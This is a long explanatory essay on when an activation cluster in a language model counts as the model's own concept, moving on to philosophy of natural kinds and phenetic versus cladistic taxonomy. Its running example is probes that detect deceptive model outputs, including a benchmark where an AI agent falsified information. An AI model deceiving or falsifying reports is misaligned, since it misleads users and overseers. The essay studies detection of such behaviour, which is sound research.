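# When a cluster in a neural network's activations counts as the model's own concept

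## What is claimed when a cluster is called a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through a long series of numerical steps. The network learns these steps in training, and nobody writes them by hand or labels them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for structure in these steps and name what they find. They have reported structures for deception, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge. But people supply the names, the methods and most of the example sentences. A group of internal states may be called "deception" because the model works with a concept of deception, or because a researcher sorted the sentences that way beforehand and then recovered that sorting.

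### Activations, clusters and directions

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer produces an activation, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this total as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. A neuron is a single hidden unit, one number that passes through its own nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero).

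An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A cluster is a set of activations that lie closer to one another than to the rest, by some chosen measure. A direction is a line in the same space, and researchers treat an activation's position along it as the strength of some property.

One of the lie detectors compared in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. In a two-dimensional example, if the deceptive average is (4, 3) and the honest average is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting a new activation (2, 1) onto this direction means multiplying entry by entry and adding: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The two averages project to 4.8 and −0.2, so the halfway mark is 2.3 and the new sentence narrowly counts as honest. The activation (6, −2)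 also projects to 2.0, so the reading doesn't distinguish it from (2, 1), even though they are 5 units apart, as far as the two averages are from each other.

The detector in this example is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an analyst's labels from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained without labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

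In steering, researchers instead change the activations along a direction and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Adding three times (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a reading of 5.0 along that direction, and the later layers then compute from the altered numbers. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount the best-known case in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet and increased its activation. When they asked the model for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it named the bridge.

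### Four claims about one cluster

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and labelled the arguments for wrong answers deceptive. They took the activation at the end of each argument and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on larger models, and more than 90 per cent on versions tuned for reasoning.

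So activations of deceptive sentences fall in one region, more or less, and activations of honest ones in another. Someone looks at this and says that the model has a concept of deception. That could mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The activations carry the distinction. Given an activation, one can tell whether the sentence was deceptive.
2. The network uses the distinction. What happens in later layers depends on it.
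3. The cluster means deception, and not something else that went along with deception in these sentences.
4. The model as a whole can bring the concept to bear: it can reason with it in new settings and report on it.

A successful probe supports the modest claim that a network's activations carry a distinction. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it scored a falsifying case above a clean one about 98 times in 100. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns, it detected only 18.9 per cent of the cases. The falsifying agent was Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which was only reading Gemini's transcripts. A network that retains most of the information in a text will probably carry many distinctions that play no part in what it does.

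Showing that a model uses a cluster requires intervening on its activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal inference in interpretability, discusses the parallel case of refusal. If activations predict whether a model refuses a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may also claim that effect for the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues complain that the literature often reports decodability as if it were evidence of a causal effect, or of something stronger. Classification accuracy such as Boxo's, however high, can show only that the activations carry the information, not that the model uses it.

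Even if the network uses the cluster, it might be using it as a sign of something other than deception. How the examples were labelled therefore matters a great deal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common method, which is to feed in a true statement as the model's response, after either an honest or a dishonest system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). The probe learns to tell which prompt came first. The researchers drop the last five tokens of each response so that the probe cannot pick up whether the statement turned out true or false, and they take what remains to reflect the model's intent. That may be right, but the words are the same in both cases and the model chose none of them, so the cluster could equally stand for "the instructions above ask for dishonesty".

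*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone else to have a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and plain error all produce falsehoods without deception. When a model argues for an unlikely answer because it was asked to, this looks closer to role play than to deception, and Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that their set-up captures true deception.

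The same problem arises with more ordinary concepts. A unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might be responding to bridges in general, or to famous landmarks. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the Anthropic team therefore also checked that the strongest responses came only when the bridge was present. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many dictionary entries whose automatically written labels failed to match their behaviour. A good geometrical match is also inconclusive, because models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

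The claim that a concept belongs to the model as a whole is stronger still. A model might have a cluster that means deception and affects how it grades essays, but has no connection to how it negotiates or what it answers when someone asks about lying. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the last of these, whether a model can report what a concept means. They added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only that word's embedding, the list of numbers the model receives for the word, until requests containing it produced wrong answers. They never gave the model a definition, but when they asked for one, it wrote of "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with truncated sentences and missing words. To a human reader this is an odd description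 of being wrong. Yet when the researchers replaced an invented word with the model's own description of it, the description usually steered the answers nearly as well as the word had, and for wrong answers it did better.

A model can report accurately on itself without introspection, because its training data includes a lot of text about similar systems. Williams and colleagues describe a test that addresses this, in which a model is credited with privileged access only if it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

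### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. This distinction keeps the claim about meaning separate from the others. In the running example, the vehicle is a region of activation space, and deception is its proposed content. Anyone who calls the region a "deception cluster" combines the two and assumes that the region represents deception.

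Several directions in a model's activations may also represent the same content. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception, removed the direction it found from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They counted about 20 usable directions in one model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger ones. Accuracy alone cannot establish which of these directions, if any, is the model's concept of deception.

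Interpretability researchers mostly speak of features, a word used both for vehicles (what does the representing) and for content (what is represented). The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. One influential paper describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but also says that a neuron recognises "dog related features", which are in the picture of the dog.

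The word "feature" is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", even though it looks like a mixture of two. The second is a property that humans understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure nobody has yet described. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote the paper with this definition in mind, but they called it slightly circular and advised against settling on any definition too early. The third definition also has the awkward consequence that what counts as a feature for a small model depends on what some larger model would do.

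The meaning of "feature" has not settled since. Joshi and colleagues list four current uses: single neurons, directions, dictionary entries, and parts of a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task). They themselves call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature and leave it to later evidence whether the subspace means anything. Barez and colleagues set a much stricter standard, defining a feature as a geometric structure whose activity both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. Their survey is slightly inconsistent, because its running text ties features to concepts that humans can interpret, while its formal definition drops that condition. Each of Boxo's directions is already a feature under Joshi and colleagues'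 definition, but none counts as one under Barez and colleagues' definition until someone tests its causal role by intervening. The word is least misleading when it refers only to the vehicle, a unit of activity that someone says stands for something.

### Natural in the world, or the model's own

People who ask whether a cluster is "real" often conflate two questions. The first is whether the category is natural, meaning that its members share properties for a reason in the world, so that what one learns from some of them holds for others. The second is whether the category belongs to the model. A category can meet either condition without the other.

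Alpha-helices, the coils into which stretches of protein fold, may be both a natural category and a model's own. Their chemistry makes them a category regardless of how anyone classifies them. The interpretability company Goodfire found features for them in Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on DNA sequences from all domains of life. Whether they are also Evo 2's own category depends partly on steering experiments, which Goodfire called promising but early. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* adds that the model encodes the evolutionary relations between species as distances along a curved surface. Those relations are equally natural, but this finding alone shows only what information the activations carry.

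A category can be natural and still come from the analyst rather than the model. Nouns and verbs are among the most natural categories in language, and a linear probe can read a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, with more than 97 per cent accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues recount that when Elazar and colleagues removed the information such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. BERT therefore seems to have made little use of part of speech, even though a probe could read it from the activations.

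The opposite case, a category that is the model's own but gerrymandered, turned up by accident. Hewitt and colleagues had trained another invented word to produce one-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, the list included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer" without using the invented word in the prompt. Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the invented word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The experimenters didn't create this grouping, since the frozen weights already responded to it, and lacking something and being brief don't form a natural kind. The grouping may not be very alien, because a person might also guess that a lack answer is a skimpy one. The evidence is also behavioural and doesn't locate a cluster. Still, "lack" affects the length of the model's answers in a way that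 its dictionary meaning wouldn't predict.

Some categories are neither natural nor the model's own. Hewitt and Liang assigned labels at random and found that probes could fit those with high accuracy too (Joshi and colleagues also describe this work). A researcher who looked only at the accuracy might have called such a random category a concept.

Whether deception is a single kind of thing and whether a model treats it as one are both hard questions. A feint on a football pitch and a forged invoice both fit the standard definition, but whether findings about feints also hold for forgeries depends on what deception is. Probing a model can't settle that, and settling it would not show that any model sorts its inputs the same way.

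## Natural kinds: what makes a category more than a convenient grouping

Whether findings about feints carry over to forgeries depends on whether deception is a natural kind, and philosophers disagree about what makes a category a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines such a kind as one whose boundaries come from nature and not from what people want or do. Such kinds are supposed to explain why scientific inferences work. But several philosophers now think that a category can support inference even if human interests helped to draw its boundaries.

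### Green, grue and similarity

Some categories let people infer from the cases they have seen to the cases they haven't, and others don't. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. Goodman (1984) calls an emerald grue if someone examined it before a given time and found it green, or if nobody had examined it by then and it is blue. Suppose the time is midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who generalises with "green" expects the first new emerald examined tomorrow to be green, and someone who generalises with "grue" expects it to be blue. Both reason from true evidence and use the same form of argument, so Goodman concluded that a valid induction also needs the right categories. Philosophers call a predicate projectible if it carries over from observed cases to unobserved ones, as "green" does.

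The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to rule it out, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose an emerald is "bleen" if someone examined it before midnight and found it blue, or if nobody had and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as "examined before midnight and grue, or not so examined and bleen".

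Goodman's answer was that "green" is the right category because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions. Entrenchment may describe which categories people trust, but it doesn't explain why those categories succeed. It also gives little help with neural networks, where the competing categories are often equally familiar. For the probe trained on honest and dishonest system prompts, the candidates were "deceptive" and "under instructions to be dishonest". Both are ordinary English descriptions, so we can't use entrenchment to choose between them.

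W. V. Quine took up the problem in a 1969 paper called "Natural Kinds". He began with a puzzle about ravens, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, summarised in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987). A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is an instance of this second version, yet nobody thinks that leaves tell us about ravens. Quine's diagnosis was that a category can be projectible when its complement isn't. Ravens have a lot in common, and non-ravens don't. The same may be true of deceptive and non-deceptive sentences, in which case a lie detector that averages over all the honest ones is treating a leftover class as if it were a kind. (McCarthy thought that AI researchers should evade Quine's problem rather than solve it.)

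Green emeralds seem more alike than grue ones, and Quine asked why our innate sense of similarity should lead to better predictions than tossing a coin would. Part of his answer, quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), was that natural selection presumably produced this sense, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Scientists later replace it with standards of similarity that come from their theories. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes this as a process of correction, in which scientists revise a category until its members share projectible, explanatory properties. Human judgements of similarity did not evolve to fit the inside of a language model, so interpretability researchers probably need these corrections more than most scientists do.

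Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* represents objects as points in a space with a dimension for each property, so that similar objects lie close together. Robins plotted by mass and volume fall close to a line, so anyone who knows a robin's mass can estimate its volume. When all birds are plotted, robins and sparrows lie near the centre of the cluster, and penguins and ostriches lie farther out. There may be no set of properties that all birds and only birds have, but Yudkowsky argues that a definition such as "feathered flying things" can still work, because it only has to direct the listener to the right cluster. On his view, the clusters exist before the category, which people form by observing them.

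An activation space looks like a ready-made example of this picture. But Yudkowsky's map of birds uses a distance that matches human judgements of similarity as closely as possible, which brings back Quine's question. Someone who plotted emeralds with grueness as one axis would find the grue ones close together.

### Hennig on "true" clusters

Even with the points and distances fixed, there may be several correct ways to divide them. Christian Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that the answer depends on what the clustering is for. (Christian Hennig is a statistician, not to be confused with Willi Hennig, the biologist who founded cladistics.)

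One of Hennig's examples is a ball of points with a wide ring of other points around it. Most people see two clusters, the ball and the ring. If the ball has radius 1 and the ring radius 10, opposite points on the ring are 20 units apart, while neither is more than 11 from any point in the ball. So the ring is a cluster if clusters are groups with gaps between them, but a very poor one if the members of a cluster should be close together. The popular method k-means chooses k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its own cluster. With two centres, it divides the plane along a straight line, so it can't separate the ball from the ring. Hennig argues that this is a failure of k-means, as textbooks often present it, only if the user wanted gaps. Someone who wants to show a single typical image for each group in a picture library needs groups whose members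 lie near a centre, which k-means is designed to find.

In another example, Hennig mixes data from five bell-shaped distributions. The mixture has only four peaks and, at a suitable cut-off, three regions of high density. K-means with five centres doesn't recover the five original distributions either. Each of these divisions is "true" by its own definition of a cluster. Hennig lists 13 properties that people want from clusters, including small internal distances, wide gaps, stability and roughly equal sizes, and notes that some of them conflict in some datasets. Clusters also depend on the choice of variables. Students might cluster one way by their marks in science and another way by their marks in the humanities, and no automatic procedure can determine which of these a researcher should care about.

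This does not make clustering arbitrary. Hennig distinguishes constructive aims, where a researcher only needs a useful way to split the data, from realist aims, where the researcher is looking for a real difference behind the data. A researcher with a realist aim has to say what the difference is and how it would show up in the measurements. The difference between men and women, for instance, is real but may not produce separate clusters in an attitude survey. Hennig regards natural kinds as a human construct, but one that reflects the real experience that some distinctions seem inescapable.

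This seems right, and it means that the shape of a cloud of points can't establish that the cloud is a kind. Evidence about how the points were produced might. If one machine had produced the ball and another the ring, that would be a reason to separate them that didn't depend on how anyone prefers to group points.

### Boyd's account, with disease as the example

The philosopher Richard Boyd defined natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters, which are families of properties that often occur together because something keeps them together. Either some of the properties favour the others, or an underlying mechanism maintains them, or both. The word "homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes how a body keeps its temperature steady. A member of a kind can lack some of the properties, so the kind has no strict definition and its boundary may be blurry.

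Boyd held that kinds support induction because scientists fit their categories to the causal structure of the world. Grue doesn't fit that structure, since nothing about being examined before midnight makes an emerald green. Boyd's view lies between essentialism and conventionalism. Essentialists hold that all members of a kind share an essential property, as all gold atoms have 79 protons. This suits chemistry, but biologists have found no such property for species. Conventionalists hold that people simply decide where to draw the lines between kinds.

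Chloé de Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) applies the account to medicine. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and recruit other immune cells that do further damage. The loss of myelin leaves plaques and impairs signals through the damaged nerves. This process explains symptoms such as the loss of vision caused by a plaque on the optic nerve. It also explains why lesions appear on brain scans, why many patients improve on drugs that dampen the immune system, and why disability tends to increase as more myelin disappears. A doctor who finds some of these features in a patient can therefore expect others.

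Patients with "fever of unknown origin", by contrast, share a symptom, but the label doesn't imply that they have anything else in common, so a drug that works for one may do nothing for the next. De Canson denies that this category is a disease, although each patient in it may well have one.

Low iron is a more instructive case because it can be measured objectively. Many people have slightly low iron without symptoms, which de Canson doesn't count as a disease. In iron deficiency anaemia, the shortage reduces haemoglobin, so the tissues receive too little oxygen and the patient becomes breathless and dizzy. A blood transfusion can help because it supplies healthy red cells. The same low reading can therefore occur with or without this mechanism, and much the same could be true of a reading along a direction in a network.

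De Canson also distinguishes the mechanism that sustains a disease from what first caused it. Smoking can cause both lung cancer and coronary heart disease, but these are different diseases, because uncontrolled cell division sustains one and reduced blood flow to the heart sustains the other. The mechanism doesn't have to be known. Nobody understands how multiple sclerosis produces fatigue, but on this view the disease is a kind if a suitable mechanism exists.

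Injuries fit less well. A broken bone is a state of affairs rather than a mechanism, yet it reliably brings pain and a characteristic X-ray. De Canson replies that doctors don't call injuries diseases. That protects the claim about diseases, but injuries are still an example of properties that occur together for a good reason without a mechanism in the required sense. Boyd's wider wording might cover them, since it allows that some of the properties may simply favour the others.

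### Who decides where the mechanism ends?

Boyd hoped that mechanisms would draw the boundaries of kinds so that people didn't have to. In 2009 the philosopher Carl Craver objected that people also draw the boundaries of mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, divide the objection into three problems:

- **Boundaries.** Someone has to decide which of the many factors that influence a process are parts of it. Multiple sclerosis could begin with the T cells' attack or with whatever triggered the attack.
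- **Level of detail.** Two processes can be the same in outline and different in their particulars.
- **No one-to-one match.** People contract HIV in different ways and end up with the same disease process, while syphilis can lead to quite different conditions in its late stage. The classification then depends on which part of the causal chain the investigator looks at.

Craver adds that the account may be circular. On this account, the liver cells in two people belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains them, but we then need to explain what makes two mechanisms the same kind.

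De Canson addresses boundaries by pointing to a large literature about which parts belong to a mechanism, but she doesn't choose a theory from it, so the question still needs an answer. Her reply about the level of detail is better. People's interests determine which of several nested categories they use, but the world limits which categories are available. In the relapsing-remitting form of multiple sclerosis, certain T cells help to repair some of the myelin, and in the primary-progressive form this never happens. Whether these are two diseases or two forms of one depends on what a doctor or researcher is trying to do, and medical work can continue without settling the question. But nobody's purposes could make a single disease out of multiple sclerosis and cardiovascular disease, because no mechanism underlies those two and nothing else.

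Khalidi also tried to avoid the problems Craver raised, by replacing mechanisms with a looser notion on which natural kinds are highly connected nodes in networks of causes. Onishi and Serpico show that the problems return when someone draws the network. If property A produces an effect together with either B or C, the diagram can have one node for "A with B or C", or separate nodes for "A with B" and "A with C", so the number of kinds depends on which diagram is drawn. They doubt that automation would remove the difficulty. Some machine-learning methods extract large-scale causes from fine-grained data, but the analyst still chooses the algorithm and its settings.

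Onishi and Serpico accept that interests can't be eliminated from classification, but they deny that this makes it a matter of opinion. People choose their purposes, but whether a classification serves a given purpose depends on the world. Some useful categories are also less natural than others. Japanese diners distinguish Echizen crab from Matsuba crab, which differ greatly in taste and price, but both are the same species, named according to where boats landed them. The distinction rests on real differences but serves a very narrow purpose, which seems to be what people mean when they call it artificial. A "deception" cluster that helped only with one benchmark would be artificial in the same way.

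### Slater's alternative: stability without a mechanism

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that inference depends on the properties staying together, whatever the reason. Having a mechanism doesn't guarantee this. A thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep a room warm if its wiring is unreliable. A mechanism may not be necessary either. Fruit flies of two species that don't interbreed remain very similar, partly because they inherited the same traits and nothing has disturbed those traits since.

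Slater calls the stability that kinds need "cliquish". Suppose Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim always go around together. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can infer that Sarah and Tim are probably nearby, but not how long they will stay. Likewise, a cluster of properties P, Q, R, S and T is cliquishly stable if many of its smaller combinations, such as P with R and T, make it probable that a good number of the five, though not necessarily all, are present.

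The connection must also be robust, meaning that it would still have held under different circumstances. Fifty reds in a row on a fair roulette wheel are no reason to expect another, because the run could easily have gone otherwise. Slater requires the connection to survive only the changes relevant to the inquiry. He borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, who reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because the small group of founders happened to lack the gene variant for type B. A different winter 12,000 years ago might have changed that. But the generalisation is stable enough for an emergency doctor, who wants to know what would happen if a transfusion came sooner or with more saline. A category can therefore be a natural kind for one field and not for another.

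Onishi and Serpico argue that if a kind is only a stable cluster of known properties, as Slater holds, it provides no reason to expect a new property. In 2013 Burrows and Sutton found that a young planthopper, an insect, has tiny interlocking gears on its legs that keep them in time when it jumps. Even before looking, it was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, because such an elaborate structure can't be an accident. Onishi and Serpico's other example is gold, which has different properties under different conditions. Slater could describe a separate stable cluster for each set of conditions, but he would then need to explain why they are all clusters of gold.

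A defender of Slater could answer that complex body parts found in one insect have usually turned up in others of its species, and that this track record is a reason in itself. Onishi and Serpico consider a similar reply and object that the gears might instead mark a new kind. The track record still seems to be some evidence, but it can't show which new properties to expect. Someone who knows the mechanism can often predict them. For example, someone who knows that the immune system drives multiple sclerosis can guess which untried drugs might help. Slater agrees that looking for mechanisms is often a good way to find out whether a cluster is stable, and denies only that they belong in the definition of a natural kind.

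### Applying the accounts to activations

The members of an activation cluster are the occasions on which the network's activity falls in a certain region. If the cluster is a kind, a researcher should be able to learn about some of these occasions by studying others. After studying a "deception" cluster on arguments about exam questions, the researcher should be able to make predictions about forged invoices. These might be that the model's next statement will be misleading, or that steering against the cluster's direction will make the model more candid. As with grue, the researcher can tell whether the findings support "deceptive" or "argues for an assigned wrong answer" only by testing cases where one applies and the other doesn't.

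On Slater's account, the researcher would look for a clique of signs, meaning that any two or three of them make the rest likely. For lying, the signs might be that the activation lies in the cluster's region, the answer is false, the model answers correctly when it has no reason to mislead, and the false answer disappears when the listener already knows the truth. These signs should continue to predict one another when the topic, language or wording changes. A probe's score and the analyst's label don't form a clique, because the analyst trained the probe to match the label. How widely the clique must hold depends on how the cluster will be used. A cluster that is stable only across exam questions might be good enough for a study of exam questions but useless in a general lie detector.

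On Boyd's account, it also matters what keeps the signs together. The mechanism could be a process inside the network, in which earlier layers compute that an answer will mislead the listener and add a vector to the residual stream, and later layers use that vector to produce the words. That process would play the role that the attack on myelin plays in multiple sclerosis, and it would support predictions about what the model does. But human liars may also use similar excuses and turns of phrase, and a network that only detected this style would have a cluster too. The mechanism would then be in human psychology, and the cluster would support inferences about texts but not about the model's own behavior. Or the researchers may have written all their deceptive examples from one template, in which case the template keeps the cluster together and the inferences apply only within that dataset.

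Training is a less obvious candidate. Under de Canson's distinction it is like smoking, because it caused the cluster in the past but does not sustain it now. But some philosophers allow history to unify a kind. Horses, for example, resemble one another because they descend from earlier horses.

Craver's problems also apply here. A researcher has to choose which layers to include, and whether to study deception in general or only false reports about finished work. These choices are harmless when the options are nested, like the two forms of multiple sclerosis. The many directions from which Boxo and colleagues could detect deception are harder, because either one process or many may have produced them. Slater could leave that question open as long as the predictions held, but on Boyd's account the number of kinds depends on the answer.

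A researcher following Hennig would also state beforehand what sort of cluster the claim requires. An alarm for rare lies needs a clear gap between deceptive and honest activations. Steering may need only a consistent shift from one group's average to the other's, so it could work even when the two groups overlap too heavily for an alarm to be useful.

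## Phenetic and cladistic classification in biology

Biologists can group organisms by overall similarity or by descent. Both criteria give much the same group for horses, which resemble one another and share ancestors, but they sometimes give different groups. A crocodile looks far more like a lizard than like a bird, but crocodiles and birds share a more recent common ancestor. From the mid-1960s until the 1980s, biologists argued bitterly about which criterion should decide such cases. Pheneticists used similarity and cladists used descent. Evolutionary taxonomists, the establishment when the argument began, used some of both. Most methods for finding clusters in a network's activations also group by similarity, and it is much less obvious what would count as descent in a network.

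### Overall similarity

The microbiologist Peter Sneath came to phenetics in the 1950s while trying to work out how many species belonged to *Chromobacterium*, a little-known genus of soil and water bacteria that occasionally infects people. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath (1986) recalled reading up on taxonomy and finding hardly any logic in it. The hardest problem was how much weight to give each trait. He decided to weight them all equally, because a trait seems important only when it goes along with many others. Feathers seem important because an animal with feathers will also have wings, a beak and warm blood. If a taxonomist scores all of these, the feathers need no extra weight.

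Sneath joined forces with the statistician Robert Sokal, and in 1963 they published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*. A typical phenetic procedure goes like this:

1. Score each organism on as many traits as possible.
2. For every pair of organisms, compute a similarity, such as the share of traits on which they match.
3. Join the most similar pair into a group.
4. Compute the similarity between that group and each remaining organism, as an average over the group's members. Join the most similar pair again, and continue until everything is in one tree.

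Pheneticists call this tree a phenogram. Kranke (2024), in *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees*, describes one that Gary Schnell published in 1970. It was computed at the University of Kansas from 51 measurements of gull skeletons. The points where its branches meet indicate only how similar the gulls are, although it looks like a family tree. Sneath and Sokal preferred to call the things they classified "operational taxonomic units" because the word "species" suggested evolution.

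A much smaller example shows how the procedure can produce groups that don't match ancestry. The table scores a typical lizard, crocodile and bird on eight traits. It also includes a salamander, which will be needed later. Carr (2025), in *Phenetic versus Cladistic perceptions on the classification of Birds*, names the heart and the calls as traits that crocodiles and birds share and lizards lack, although geckos do call. The other traits are standard anatomy. A gizzard is a muscular stomach that grinds food.

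| Trait | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird | Salamander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | no | no | yes | no |
| Wings | no | no | yes | no |
| Teeth | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Long bony tail | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Warm blood | no | no | yes | no |
| Four-chambered heart | no | yes | yes | no |
| Vocal calls | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gizzard | no | yes | yes | no |

The lizard and the crocodile match on five traits out of eight, a similarity of 0.625. The crocodile and the bird match on three, a similarity of 0.375, and the lizard and the bird match on none. The procedure therefore joins the lizard and the crocodile first. The bird joins last, with a similarity to the pair of about 0.19, the average of 0 and 0.375. Adding traits that all three animals share, such as a backbone, would raise all the similarities without changing their order.

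### Shared novelties

The entomologist Willi Hennig, who founded cladistics, wanted every group to consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. Biologists call such a group monophyletic, or a clade. To find clades, a cladist counts only shared derived traits as evidence, meaning new traits that arose in the group's own ancestor. Lizards and crocodiles both have teeth, but so did the ancestor of all three animals in the table, so their teeth are no evidence that they are more closely related to each other than to birds. Editors of old manuscripts similarly infer that two copies probably go back to the same faulty copy if they share an odd mistake, but not if they merely share a correct line.

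Cladists usually tell novelties from old traits by comparing the animals with a more distant relative, in this case the salamander. The salamander matches the lizard and the crocodile on all five traits those two share, so they probably kept these traits from their ancestors. The four-chambered heart, the calls and the gizzard occur in the crocodile and the bird but not in the lizard or the salamander. Cladists group the crocodile with the bird because these three traits are the shared novelties.

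With more species, some traits usually point one way and some another. Cladists then apply parsimony, which means choosing the tree that requires the fewest changes. If the crocodile and the bird form a group, each trait in the table has to change only once, for a total of eight changes. Three happened in their common ancestor and five on the way to birds. If the lizard and the crocodile form a group, those five traits still change once each. But the heart, the calls and the gizzard now need two changes each, because each of them either arose twice or arose once and then disappeared in lizards. That makes eleven changes, so the cladist prefers the tree with eight. (Pairing the lizard with the bird also takes eleven.)

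Kranke's example of a published cladogram, the cladists' tree diagram, comes from Greg Spicer's 1985 study of nine species of fairy shrimp. Spicer scored ten traits and used a parsimony program to build the tree. Two of the species have a rounded appendage at the front of the head, and in the other seven it has two lobes. The rounded form evolved later, so it is evidence that those two species belong together. All nine species' common ancestor had the two-lobed form, so sharing it doesn't make the other seven a group. A pheneticist would have counted a match on either form equally.

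### Changing the traits or the measure

The phenetic result for the lizard, the crocodile and the bird depends on how traits are counted. Someone might argue that feathers, wings and a shortened tail are parts of one adaptation to flight and shouldn't count three times. If they count once, there are six traits, and the crocodile matches the lizard on three and the bird on three. Without them, five traits remain, and the crocodile matches the lizard on two and the bird on three, so the procedure joins the crocodile with the bird. Sneath's rule of equal weights doesn't settle how to count them, because it applies only after someone has decided what counts as one trait.

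The grouping also depends on how similarity is measured. Three of the five matches between lizard and crocodile are traits that both lack, namely feathers, wings and warm blood, and oysters lack them too. Shared absences are a bit like Quine's non-ravens, which may have nothing in common except not being ravens, so a taxonomist might count only the traits that both animals have. The crocodile then shares two traits with the lizard and three with the bird, and the grouping changes again. But the crocodile and the bird also have more traits between them, which gives them more chances to match. A common correction is to divide by the number of traits that at least one of the two animals has. This gives 2/5, or 0.4, for lizard and crocodile and 3/8, or 0.375, for crocodile and bird, which narrowly puts the lizard and crocodile back together.

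None of this changes the cladist's answer. On the table's eight traits, the best tree requires eight changes and the next best requires eleven. Counting the flight traits as one trait reduces these totals to six and nine, and leaving them out reduces them to five and eight.

A bad choice of traits can mislead a cladist as well. Mice, like birds, have warm blood and four-chambered hearts, so a cladist who looked only at those two traits would group birds with mice. But this would be a mistake about evolutionary history, and other evidence could correct it. A similarity of 0.625 is correct for those eight traits and that measure, and there is no further fact for it to match. Pheneticists used far more than eight traits, so a few changes to the list would affect the result less. But there is no complete list of an animal's traits to approach, because a biologist can measure a single bone in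 any number of ways.

Impressions of similarity can change while ancestry stays the same. Carr recounts that traditional classifications set birds apart because they looked so different from scaly animals such as lizards and crocodiles. After popular works such as the *Jurassic Park* films presented dinosaurs as birdlike, grouping by perceived similarity came to agree with grouping by ancestry. *The philosophy of classification* (2007) states more generally that similarity depends on a metric, and therefore partly on the observer.

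### Homology and convergence

Birds and mammals evolved their four-chambered hearts independently, which biologists call convergence. In homology, by contrast, two species have the same structure because both inherited it from a common ancestor. The bones of a human arm and a bat's wing are homologous, although they do different jobs. Brigandt, in *Homology*, traces the idea to anatomists who worked before Darwin. In 1843 Richard Owen defined a homologue as the "same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He contrasted homologues with analogues, which have the same function but needn't be the same organ.

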